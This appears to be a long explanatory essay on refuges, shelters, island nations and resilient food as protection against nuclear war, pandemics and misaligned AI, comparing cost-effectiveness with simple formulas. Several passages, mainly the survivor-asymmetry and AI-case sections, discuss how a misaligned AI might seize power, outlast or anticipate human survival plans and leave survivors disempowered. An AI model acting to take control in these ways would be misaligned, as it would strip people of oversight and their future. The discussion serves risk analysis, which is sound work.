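# Refuges, shelters and resilient food: what they offer against nuclear war, pandemics and misaligned AI

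## Survivors, recovery and why AI is treated differently

A refuge is a place prepared so that a small group of people can survive a global catastrophe and then help civilization recover. A shelter only protects its occupants from blast, fallout or pathogens for a limited time. A bunker is a hardened underground shelter. Resilient food is food that people can produce at scale with little or no normal sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Refuges, shelters and resilient food are all precautions against disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. The disasters usually considered are nuclear war, pandemics, and sunlight-blocking catastrophes, in which smoke, volcanic ash or asteroid dust dims the sun for years and harvests fail around the world.

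People who study these dangers often rank misaligned AI above nuclear war and pandemics. Misaligned AI here means an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and is capable enough to act against humanity. Refuges and food plans are generally thought to offer little protection against it. A nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. An AI system that took control of the world might leave no survivors, or leave people alive with no say in what happened next.

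### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) separates three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response lowers the chance that it then grows into a severe global catastrophe. Resilience lowers the chance that a severe global catastrophe ends in extinction. For an engineered virus, prevention might mean tight control of access to dangerous pathogens, response might mean quarantine and vaccines, and resilience might mean a group of people whom the virus never reaches.

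Refuges and shelters are forms of resilience. Resilient food mostly is too, although if it kept billions of people alive it would also stop a catastrophe from reaching its full size, which is close to response. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin, 2018) similarly distinguishes a Plan A for preventing the catastrophe from a Plan B for surviving it. For nuclear war, it lists three lines of defence: prevent the war, shield the country from missiles, and put civilians in refuges. Planners have to prepare all three beforehand, but they rely on the second and third only if the one before fails.

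Because a danger must get through every layer to kill everyone, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply three probabilities: *c*, that a catastrophe happens; *g*, that it becomes global if it happens; and *e*, that it ends in extinction if it becomes global. If *c* is 10%, *g* is 20% and *e* is 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves the total, so a funder should look for the probability that is cheapest to halve, whatever its starting size. Sometimes one layer can't be improved. A large asteroid impact would do global damage almost at once, so *g* is close to 1, and the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. Where all three layers can still improve, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour spreading a large budget across them, since the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. A small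 budget may be best spent on a single layer.

### Why pay for something that saves few people

Refuges look like poor value by the ordinary standards of public safety. A hypothetical refuge that costs $100 million, holds 100 people and has a 1% chance of saving them would save one life on average, at a cost of $100 million. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at about $12 million when it assessed safety rules in 2021.

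Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, accepts that the cost per life saved would be unimpressive, but points out that the cost per future generation allowed to exist could be very low. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic form of this reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes. The online entry *Derek Parfit* lists them as peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people think the larger loss is between the first and second, but Parfit thought it was between the second and third. With about 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the 100% war would kill another 80 million. The 100% war would also prevent all future generations from existing, and if humanity could last for many thousands of years, they are the great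 majority of all the people there would ever be.

The argument depends on how much those later people count. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson partly motivates longtermism with the premise that a person's wellbeing has the same moral value whether they are born in 1960 or 2960. Longtermism is roughly the view that in some of the most important decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. For a longtermist, a refuge that turned the 100% war into the 99% war, or even into a war with a few hundred survivors who later recovered, would be worth far more than the lives of the people inside it.

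Some philosophers deny that it is a loss if people who would have lived never exist. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that adding a child to a world makes it neither better nor worse, other things being equal. If that is right, most of Parfit's extra loss disappears, and with it most of the case for a refuge. Critics surveyed by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) in *Extinction of the human species* raise a political objection, arguing that attention to hypothetical future lives can distract from catastrophes that existing peoples, particularly marginalised and indigenous ones, are already living through.

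Both objections weaken the case for refuges more than the case for resilient food. A refuge protects a few hundred people at most, so its value comes almost entirely from the generations after them. A food plan that worked could keep a large part of the present population alive. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) argues that such a plan would be a cheap way to save lives now, even without counting future generations.

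### The survivor asymmetry

The survivor asymmetry is the claim that nuclear war and pandemics would probably leave survivors able to recover, while a takeover by misaligned AI would not. People often conflate its two parts, which are whether anyone survives and whether the survivors can regain control of their future.

The evidence on whether humanity would survive a nuclear war or a natural pandemic is fairly reassuring. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly, but cites one group of modellers who estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Another group expects less soot and a milder outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh also knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the primary cause of extinction. Engineered pathogens are harder to dismiss. Published judgements of the chance that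 they cause human extinction range from "extremely low" to the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 30 this century.

Recovery is much less certain than survival. Denkenberger and colleagues list several reasons why civilization might not recover after a collapse: earlier generations have already used up the easily reached fossil fuels and minerals, and the stable climate of the last 10,000 years and trust between people might not return. The catastrophe could also do lasting political damage, for example by making a global totalitarian regime more likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of a permanent collapse an open and important question, so the more hopeful view of nuclear war and pandemics than of AI is partly a guess.

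With AI, people disagree most about whether anyone would survive. In *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, AISafety.info addresses the objection that remote populations would survive, as they would in a nuclear war. It replies that a nuclear explosion has a blast radius and people develop antibodies during a pandemic, but an AI in control of the world could keep expanding its industry until the Earth was uninhabitable, without hunting people down. By contrast, analysts writing in Scientific American tested several extinction scenarios and concluded that none could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out, partly because the AI would have to make extinction its goal and gain control of the physical systems needed to cause it.

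These positions conflict less than they seem to. The Scientific American analysts considered how an AI might try to destroy humanity, while AISafety.info assumes the AI has already won. The sceptical analysis is a good reason to think winning would be difficult, but it has less bearing on what would happen afterwards.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* starts from the same point and reaches a less absolute conclusion. The author guesses that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, literal human extinction is around 25% likely and about half of the people then alive die in expectation. The figure is not higher partly because keeping humans alive would take very little of such an AI's resources, so even a faint preference for doing so might be enough. The author calls the topic very speculative, and a commenter on the post thought such a preference much less likely.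 But even if the 25% is right, the survivors in the other three-quarters of cases are still disempowered. Besides the cold, hunger and conflict with each other that survivors of a nuclear war face, they would face the AIs that caused the catastrophe, still in charge. The second part of the asymmetry therefore looks a good deal firmer than the first, and it is enough to make the outcome very bad even without extinction.

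### A formula for comparing measures

To compare a food programme with a refuge, or either of them with spending on AI safety, it helps to break the benefit into factors:

gain per dollar = *p* × *T* × *L* × *m* / *C*

- *p* is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens.
- *T* is the number of years for which the measure stays useful.
- *L*, the long-term loss, is the share of humanity's future value that one should expect to lose if the catastrophe happens.
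- *m*, the mitigation share, is the fraction of that loss that the measure would prevent.
- *C* is the cost in dollars.

The inputs to the resilient-food part of Denkenberger and colleagues' model correspond closely to these five. *L* is a share because nobody knows how to estimate the total value of the future. It covers both the case where everyone dies and the case where the survivors never recover, since the future is lost in either.

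This example for nuclear war uses round numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Suppose the chance of war is 0.5% per year and a $100 million preparedness programme stays useful for 20 years. The chance of war in that time is about 0.005 × 20, or 10%. If a war would on average destroy 20% of the value of humanity's future, the expected loss is 10% of 20%, or 2%. A programme that prevented a tenth of that loss would save 0.2% of the future's value. Dividing by $100 million gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, or two parts in a hundred billion. The number is tiny, but it is a share of everything humanity might ever achieve. It is also an average over the whole programme, and the last dollar would probably do less good than the first.

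Multiplying *p* by *T* approximates the chance of at least one war in *T* years. If every year carries the same risk, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. In the example, that is 9.5%, close enough to 10%. The approximation works only while *p* × *T* is small. At 1% a year for a century, it gives 100%, but the exact chance is 63%.

### The AI case as people usually describe it

For a takeover by misaligned AI, the usual assumption is that *L* is close to 1. Denkenberger and colleagues make it explicitly: unlike a food catastrophe, an AI catastrophe would in their view probably mean extinction or the irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. (This also assumes that a future run by such an AI would contain little of value in itself.)

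If *p* and *T* stay as they were in the nuclear example and *L* rises from 20% to 100%, the expected loss rises from 2% of the future to 10%. A project that made the catastrophe 1% less likely, in relative terms, would be worth five times as much as one that did the same for nuclear war. This is a large part of why AI comes first on many lists. The rest of the explanation is the probability of catastrophe. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten this century. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats this figure as an informed judgement that involves some guesswork.

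If survivors cannot recover control whatever they have stored or built, *m* is close to 0 for a measure that acts only after a takeover. The whole product is then also close to 0, however large *L* is. Preventing an AI takeover is worth so much because the takeover would be permanent, and for the same reason a refuge would be of almost no use after one.

This reasoning has a gap, because a high *L* does not by itself imply a low *m*. Suppose an asteroid impact would kill everyone except the people in one well-stocked refuge. The loss without the refuge would be total, but the refuge might avert most of it, so *L* and *m* are both high. The low *m* for AI depends on a further premise, that the danger, unlike an asteroid, is an agent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for a threat from deliberate actors, human or machine, who try to reach everybody and can therefore anticipate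 people's survival plans and respond to them. Beckstead relies on the same premise to class runaway AI as "overkill", a catastrophe too destructive for people in a refuge to survive.

The premise fits a completed takeover by a very capable system, but it fits lesser failures badly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that existing definitions of "loss of control" vary widely. Some require only that humans lose reliable oversight of a system, while others require that they have no clear path to regaining control. The International AI Safety Report for 2026, as summarised by ASIS International, describes regaining control as potentially expensive or even impossible, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. If control can still be regained, people can act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani,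 Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency planning for such cases. This planning belongs to the response layer of the three-layer scheme, and its value does not depend on anyone emerging from a refuge.

A small *m* can also matter. With the probability, time and cost from the nuclear example and *L* at 1, a measure against AI would do as much good per dollar as the nuclear programme if it prevented 2% of the loss. A measure that prevented 0.1% would do a twentieth as much. The practical dispute is over whether *m* for any refuge, shelter or food plan is closer to 2% or to zero, and there has been no takeover from which to measure it.

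## Purpose-built refuges for a small population

Since 2007 several writers have proposed a refuge whose only purpose would be to keep one or two hundred people alive until they could repopulate the Earth. The mitigation share *m* for such a refuge is large only if its occupants survive when nearly everyone else dies, so the debate is mostly about how often that would happen.

### How few survivors would be enough

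Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, treats the problem as an economist would, starting from how often disasters of each size occur. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event with a severity *S* above some level *s* roughly follows a power law:

P(*S* > *s*) = *k* × *s*^(−α)

A small α means that huge events are not much rarer than moderate ones. Published estimates of α are 0.41 for deaths in both wars and earthquakes. When α is below 1, most of the expected deaths come from the few largest events. Hanson suspects that social collapse after the disaster would cause many of those deaths, since modern production needs electricity, water, transport and much else at once, and a long failure in one can bring down the rest.

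No data cover events that kill almost everyone, so Hanson has to guess how the curve continues, and the case for a refuge depends on the guess. If people are all about equally vulnerable, a disaster leaves either a large population or nobody, and a refuge hardly ever makes the difference. If they vary a great deal in how well they can resist, through distance, stockpiles or health, then deaths *D* approach the total population *T* only gradually:

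1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

When *S* is much larger than *T*, about *T*²/*S* people survive. Doubling the severity then halves the number of survivors instead of killing everyone, and some disasters would leave a few hundred or a few dozen people alive.

Hanson assumes that humanity needs 100 survivors living near each other, because groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. (Founding groups that died out left no descendants to study, so this evidence is probably too encouraging.) With the war data and the gradual curve, the chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people is about 1 in 500,000 per year. With the abrupt curve, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 1,000 per year, but a refuge could do little to reduce it.

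Lowering the number of survivors needed also helps. Halving it would make extinction about 25% less frequent, and Hanson suggests that a sperm bank might supply the genetic diversity that a tiny group lacks. Hanson also says that cutting the requirement from 1,000 people to 10 would make extinction fifty times less frequent, but at 25% per halving the correct factor is about seven. Hanson calls the analysis very crude.

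Hanson imagines a refuge of hidden rooms deep in a mine, with supplies, a way to watch the surface and a way to keep others out. It would house real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, with the tools they use, because a hundred people can't run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Machines would soon break, and most books would be of no practical use. Hanson would rotate the occupants through a protected region to keep their skills fresh, and run trials to see whether they could return to a simple life outside. Full recovery might take 20,000 years, but Hanson considers the delay minor compared with extinction.

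Matheny (2007), in a passage that Beckstead quotes, suggested that a refuge permanently housing about 100 people would be more cost-effective on Earth than in space. Matheny knew of bunkers for political leaders and vaults for seeds, but of no remote, self-sufficient and permanently occupied refuge meant to protect humanity from a range of extinction events. Repetition makes the figure of 100 look better supported than it is. Matheny credits it to Hanson, who adopted it as a reference point for the analysis.

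### Permanent staff, decades of supplies and a reactor

*Existential Risks* (Jebari, 2014) gives the fullest description of such a refuge and a different reason for building one. Jebari is mainly concerned with "black swan" extinction events, which nobody has foreseen. Engineers can't list every way a nuclear power plant might fail either, so they add safety barriers that are independent of one another and each sufficient alone. A castle with a moat, high walls and a secret way out is an old example. An underground refuge would be such a barrier for humanity as a whole, and its designers would not have to know which catastrophe was coming.

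Jebari would keep about 150 people in the refuge, a number based on a proposed limit on how many stable relationships one person can maintain. They would live there at all times, because people who flee to a shelter during a pandemic may already be infected. Most would be 18 to 40 years old, with a balanced sex ratio, and the refuge would also store frozen embryos. The state would draft the occupants by lot, as it drafts jurors, and pay them a small amount. Replacements would enter every year or so, after a quarantine of at least a few weeks. A few engineers, doctors, psychologists and horticulturalists would keep the refuge running.

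Supplies would have to last for decades, so the occupants would grow plants without soil and raise fish in tanks. Lighting and heating the farms would take more electricity than diesel generators could practically supply for that long, so Jebari proposes a small nuclear reactor, citing one design that runs for 30 years without refuelling. Gardens, exercise and useful work would help reduce boredom and conflict. Both were serious problems in the sealed Biosphere 2 experiment, where food and oxygen also ran short. The refuge's doors would lock from the inside. To prevent a rash exit, they might also lock automatically for a time after a signal such as a collapse in share prices, or open only by majority vote.

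Parts of this plan conflict. Jebari wants the location to be a state secret, but a refuge that drafted 150 new people every year would have 3,000 former occupants after 20 years. A quarantine of a few weeks would also miss a disease with a longer incubation period, and a similar danger led Jebari to want permanent occupation.

Jebari and Hanson also disagree about what to store. Jebari would store solar cells, manufacturing equipment and a large archive of science and culture, because a second industrial revolution might be hard now that the easily reached coal and oil are gone. Hanson thinks the loss of these resources would probably matter little, because past growth rates don't seem to have depended much on them. If Hanson is wrong, a refuge of hunter-gatherers could save the species but not most of what longtermists want to preserve.

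The published cost figure for the refuge is based on a comparison with an Ohio-class submarine, not on an engineering estimate. The submarine has a reactor and a crew of 155, and costs about $2 billion. Jebari allows that the refuge might cost ten times as much. That gives a range of $13 million to $130 million per occupant, excluding running costs, for which Jebari gives no figure.

### Cutting the refuge off from the surface

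*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets a stricter standard called surface-independence, which requires a refuge to be completely isolated from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. This isolation protects the occupants from the catastrophe and from desperate or hostile survivors. A pandemic refuge may not need to be so isolated. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) describes a study by Baum and Vanessa Adams that treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19.

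Food is the first difficulty. Stockpiles are simple but take up space. Growing plants also freshens the air, but it can make the refuge more dependent on the surface. A refuge could instead make food by chemical synthesis, which Baum and colleagues consider more energy-efficient than photosynthesis, though the food might be less pleasant to eat.

Energy use could also make a sealed underground refuge too hot to live in, because nearly all the power that lamps, pumps and people use ends up as heat, and rock carries heat away slowly. Baum and colleagues suggest spreading the heat through pipes in the surrounding rock, or building next to flowing groundwater or inside ice. A refuge can also release heat at the surface, but then it again depends on conditions there.

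### Beckstead's objections

None of this engineering helps if the right kind of catastrophe never comes. Beckstead describes a refuge as a bet on three things together:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive its initial impact.
3. They then have advantages that let them help civilization recover when people outside could not do so alone.

Beckstead reviews the catastrophes that earlier writers had proposed and asks which could meet the second and third conditions, setting aside how likely each one is.

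| Category | Catastrophes | Prospects for a refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanomachines, physics disasters, the end of a simulated universe | The occupants die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Enough people and resources remain outside |
| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | The damage is permanent or lasts too long |
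| Sole survivors | Possibly engineered pandemics and cobalt bombs | Decisive, but very unlikely to arise |
| Food crisis | Nuclear winter, supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets | Some value from isolation |
| Social collapse | An unprecedented war or pandemic | Some value from coordination |

Runaway AI counts as overkill because it could act against any survivors, a claim that a later section examines in detail.

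Beckstead grants that there would be a clear and compelling reason to build refuges if the people in them were likely to be the only survivors of several kinds of catastrophe. But very few catastrophes could quickly kill everyone outside and leave a well-built refuge intact. Even the immediate effects of an all-out nuclear war would not kill everyone outside. A 1979 US government study estimated that such a war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of the Soviet population within 30 days.

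A cobalt bomb is a nuclear weapon whose casing turns into radioactive cobalt-60 when it explodes. The physicist Leó Szilárd argued in 1950 that such weapons could cause human extinction. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so an underground refuge with a very large food supply might conceivably outlast it. However, nobody is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb, and a 1950 analysis found that the material was unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Jebari takes the weapon more seriously and thinks contaminated areas would stay lethal for about 60 years, in which case the 30-year reactor would need new fuel halfway through.

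An engineered pandemic is the more serious candidate for a disaster that only a refuge's occupants would survive, but the disease would also have to reach more than 100 peoples who live with little or no outside contact. Beckstead can imagine an attacker spraying the pathogen on them from aircraft, or using one that spreads through animals or the environment, but thinks either would be extremely difficult.

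A weaker version of the pandemic argument is more plausible. Isolated peoples might survive but never develop advanced technology, and some historians think modern industry arose only because of an unusual set of cultural practices in Europe. People in a well-stocked refuge might then be the only survivors likely to rebuild modern industry. This weakens the case for Hanson's choice of occupants. Isolated peoples already keep hunting and gathering skills alive, so a refuge would add more by holding people with knowledge those societies lack.

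### What isolation and coordination could add

Beckstead is less dismissive of refuges in food crises and social collapse. A refuge could not add much to the world's food supply after a volcanic winter, since grain stores, livestock and fisheries would hold far more. But there might be enough food for some people to survive, but not everyone. If fighting or equal sharing spread the food so thinly that everyone starved, a secret and isolated refuge could be the one place where a group kept enough for itself. However, an armed gang that seized and defended a grain elevator would achieve the same result, and a remote survivalist community might too.

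Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse. With a world population of 8 billion, that is over 800,000 people, so 150 refuge occupants would add very little to the number of survivors. Many of the other survivors would know how to farm or hunt, and most buildings, farms and tools would still be there. The occupants' advantage would be having food, equipment, a range of skills and a working organisation in one place, while everyone else was scattered. Beckstead thinks this possible advantage may deserve more attention than advocates have given it.

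The value of a refuge is also hard to estimate. A group of 150 could teach its neighbours or start the first functioning town, but it could equally be a target for people who wanted its stores. Beckstead finds it "somewhat doubtful" that refuges would be crucial in either situation. Beckstead also suggests, while acknowledging that this is conjecture, that ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, or tests of ways to expand food production quickly, would do more good.

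### Does the sorting hold?

Beckstead places comets among the food crises, which is reasonable for most of them, but a very large comet probably belongs with the sole-survivor cases. Salotti (2023), in *Long Term Shelters to Avoid Humanity Extinction*, considers a comet about 100 km across. It would heat the whole surface above 100°C, boil the oceans and then bring on a very long winter. Only people deep underground might live. But Salotti puts the chance of extinction by such a comet at about 2 in a trillion over the next hundred years, so protecting against one adds almost nothing to the value of a refuge, even one that is certain to work.

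Salotti's analysis is more useful on the question of size. Founder populations show how many people a group needs to reproduce, but a sealed refuge also needs enough workers. Ten people who share two hammers each spend a fifth of the time making hammers that a lone survivor would, and sharing also saves time, to varying degrees, on farming, medicine and repairs. Salotti adds up the hours each person must work on all essential tasks after this sharing, and considers the group viable only if the total is below about 2,740 hours a year.

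On this basis, Salotti describes three kinds of refuge. The simplest relies on stored goods and lasts two or three years. The next is self-sufficient but has little margin for failure. The safest has three times the capacity it needs in every system and three times the working hours it needs. Salotti does not know whether anyone could build the safest kind within the ten years or less of warning that a comet might give, and says it might have to be an underground city for a million people. Hanson's hundred people would avoid much of this work, but only if they could soon leave the refuge for a healthy environment.

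Another weakness is that Beckstead considers catastrophes one at a time, reasoning that a combination is very improbable if its parts are largely independent. But catastrophes may not be independent. Shulman and Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a nuclear war would make humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes. A pandemic during a nuclear winter could kill people who would have survived either one alone, so a refuge could matter in some disasters that look like underkill when considered separately.

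Jebari argues that the catastrophe to worry about may not be on anyone's list. Beckstead replies that refuges suit almost none of the known scenarios, and that we should expect the same of unknown ones because the reasons are general. Most catastrophes would do too much or too little damage for a refuge to matter, or would work slowly through hunger and social breakdown.

I think this reply is only partly convincing.

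The known scenarios are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample. The two candidates for sole survival, cobalt bombs and engineered pandemics, both depend on technology from the last hundred years. New technology could produce more candidates, but it could equally produce more cases of overkill, as with AI and nanomachines. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that human extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, so past experience can't settle which kind is more common. Jebari's argument gives a reason to assign some value to an all-purpose refuge, but it does not establish how much.

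Suppose a $2 billion refuge lasts 30 years and always works, and that it matters only in Hanson's events that leave fewer than 100 people, which have a 1 in 500,000 chance per year. With *L* and *m* both equal to 1, the formula from the first section gives a gain of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the future's value per dollar. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2008 survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophes, whose median respondent gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. That is about 1 in 5,000 per year. If the refuge saved humanity in only one in ten of those cases, the gain would still be ten times larger, at 3 × 10⁻¹³. Both results rest on weak inputs, and running costs would lower them, but they suggest that most of a refuge's value lies in protection against engineered pandemics.

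### When governments should pay

Jebari's refuge would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test even if the catastrophe were certain. At $12 million per life, saving its 150 occupants is worth $1.8 billion, which is less than the refuge costs.

Prevention does much better on the same test. Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. If it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save 181,500 American lives on average. They put the benefit at $646 billion, assuming a low value per life and a steep discount for the delay.

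Shulman and Thornley class refuges as "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would build refuges on a large scale. It might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund colonies permanently cut off from the world. They think that no democratic government could keep up such a policy, and that longtermists should not press for one, partly out of respect for what their fellow citizens want.

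Their alternative is to count what citizens would be willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments. There is some precedent in US regulation, where the Department of Justice has considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year. Private charity might not raise the same sum, since many people will contribute only if they know others are too.

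$1.65 billion a year would pay for a refuge in a little over a year at Jebari's lower cost figure, and in about twelve years at the higher one. The $5 is an assumption, which Shulman and Thornley support with a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to imagine a much better future. Opinions can therefore shift, but the respondents didn't have to pay for anything. A refuge would also have to compete with other long-term projects for the money, and it becomes less valuable as prevention improves. If better biosecurity halves the chance of an extinction-level pandemic, it also halves the benefit of a refuge against one.

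### Refuges in space

A colony on the Moon or Mars would be further from most catastrophes than any mine. Jebari takes an estimate of $35 billion for a lunar base with a crew of four and scales it up to 80 people, about the number thought necessary to continue the species. The larger base would cost $700 billion to build and about $150 billion a year to run, which Jebari considers optimistic. Baum and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by adding refuges to missions that will fly anyway for scientific, political or commercial reasons.

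Most space missions that a refuge could share depend on deliveries from Earth. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, observes that a station can do useful science with regular supplies and still be no refuge from a collapse on Earth. A settlement that imports its medicines and electronic controllers might survive such a collapse only until something essential broke. In Turyshev's reference case, a settlement of 1,000 people that grows by 1% a year needs about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per resident every year. Making this equipment locally would raise average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. Nobody knows whether people can carry pregnancies and raise healthy children in low gravity, and Turyshev concludes that nobody can yet say when a population in space could become independent.

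A colony offers no protection while it is under construction, so delay reduces its benefit. Turyshev works through an illustrative example in which the chance of losing everyone on Earth is 1% over a century, spread evenly, and a finished colony would survive such an event 90% of the time. A colony that was ready today would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.90 percentage points. If it took 30 years to become independent, it could protect only against the 0.7 points of risk in the remaining 70 years, and the reduction would fall to 0.63 points. The same correction applies to refuges on Earth. A mine refuge that took five years to build and was just as reliable would reduce the risk by about 0.86 points.

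Turyshev also compares a colony with cheaper protection on Earth. Suppose the Earth option would prevent the loss 50% of the time and the colony 90%, and the colony's extra cost is a thousandth of the value society places on avoiding the loss. The colony is then the better choice only if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.25%. If the colony worked only 60% of the time, the chance would have to be above 1%. If it worked no more often than the Earth option, the extra money would buy no additional resilience, however likely the catastrophe.

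## Islands, submarines and national shelters that already exist

Remote islands, nuclear submarines and civil-defence shelters would probably keep people alive through many catastrophes, although nobody set them up to preserve humanity. Beckstead calls such places unintentional refuges and values a new refuge by how much protection it would add to what they already provide.

### Island nations

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people. They wanted countries that could shut out a disease and still have the people, resources and skills to rebuild. Australia came first, New Zealand a close second and Iceland third across nine domains covering location, population, resources and society. The ranking left out how quickly each government could close its borders. They also ask whether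 part of a country, such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island, would make a better refuge than the whole. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), they combined 14 indices into a single score, and the same three countries led in the same order, with Australia on 0.71, New Zealand on 0.64 and Iceland on 0.58.

COVID-19 was a partial test of islands as refuges. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents on regional resilience, reports that the more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer pandemic deaths. But ships kept bringing them fuel and medicine throughout, which might not happen in a much deadlier pandemic.

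Closing the border doesn't help when a catastrophe blocks sunlight, so Boyd and Wilson started with food in *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*. They took the calories each country produces per person and reduced them by the crop losses that other researchers had modelled for three sizes of nuclear war. They then excluded every country left with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. Five of the 38 island nations passed even in the worst case, in which 150 million tonnes of soot enter the upper atmosphere, though some analysts think that figure is several times too high.

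| Country | Kilocalories per person per day, 2013 | In the worst case | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |

The peer-reviewed version of the study revised some numbers but kept the conclusions. Indonesia and the Philippines failed in the worst case but passed with 5 million tonnes of soot.

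Boyd and Wilson then compared the islands on 13 factors, including food, energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, political stability, defence and health security, and averaged the ranks. Australia again came first (2.1), ahead of New Zealand (2.5) and Iceland (2.8). The gaps are small and some of the measures are crude. The communication measure, for example, is the share of people who use the internet, which is weak evidence of whether the network would keep running if cut off from the rest of the world.

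A bigger problem is that an average can hide the one shortage that stops everything else, as Boyd and Wilson's own case study of New Zealand shows. Even in the worst case, the milk powder the country normally exports would supply about 90% of its people's calories. But New Zealand imports all its refined fuel, has closed its only refinery and moves nearly all its food by road. When Boyd and Wilson wrote, only 1.2% of its vehicles were electric. It also imports lubricating oil, tyre rubber, fertilizer, electronics and many spare parts, and often flies in experts to repair essential machinery. Boyd and Wilson think the loss of trade could push the country back to something like 18th-century farming, whereas Ord had written that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not come through with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson add that earlier work on island refuges,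 including their own, may have paid too little attention to trade.

Australia is in a stronger position, since it produces more than three times the energy it uses. But it is allied with the United States and hosts an intelligence station at Pine Gap that could be a target in a nuclear war. Large numbers of refugees might also reach it through South East Asia. Iceland's drinking-water supply may be vulnerable in a nuclear winter. Jehn and colleagues cite a recent analysis that frost could then damage most drinking-water systems north of 25° latitude, and Iceland lies well north of that.

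Jehn and colleagues conclude that nowhere is resilient to every global catastrophe, and that Australia is resilient to the widest range. This supports the earlier rankings less than it seems to, because their review counts how often the literature names a country or implies that it would do well, and that literature includes Boyd and Wilson's study. Boyd is also a co-author of the review. Jehn and colleagues describe the country results as illustrative.

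### New Zealand's planning in 2026

In 2026 New Zealand had a mild version of the fuel problem when conflict in the Middle East disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Lynch (2026), in *Government finalises fuel contingency plan as rationing pushed to "last resort"*, reports that in May the country held enough petrol for 51 days and enough diesel for 44. The government had a four-phase response plan and a deal to enlarge the diesel reserve. If it could cut diesel use to a tenth of normal, the 44-day supply would last about 14 months. That would get farmers through one harvest and perhaps a second, but the effects of a nuclear winter could last for years.

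Long-term planning has improved but still has large gaps. A government briefing on resilience reached Parliament in February 2026. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *Substantial progress on national resilience briefing*, say officials have made it much better than the 2025 draft. It now mentions the global crop failures and famine that a very large volcanic eruption could cause. But it covers only six hazards, all natural, so it leaves out nuclear war, and it mentions liquid fuel only in a single phrase in an annex.

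The following month, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) replied to a request for all information about the country's plan for a nuclear winter. In *Official Information Act request relating to New Zealand's plan* (2026), it said that a search of its databases had found no documents. DPMC would manage the effects through its general system for national emergencies. That system has some value, but it can't supply diesel or spare parts that nobody has stored. New Zealand, which researchers repeatedly rank second in the world as a refuge, has therefore done little specific preparation for the role.

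### Small islands and isolated peoples

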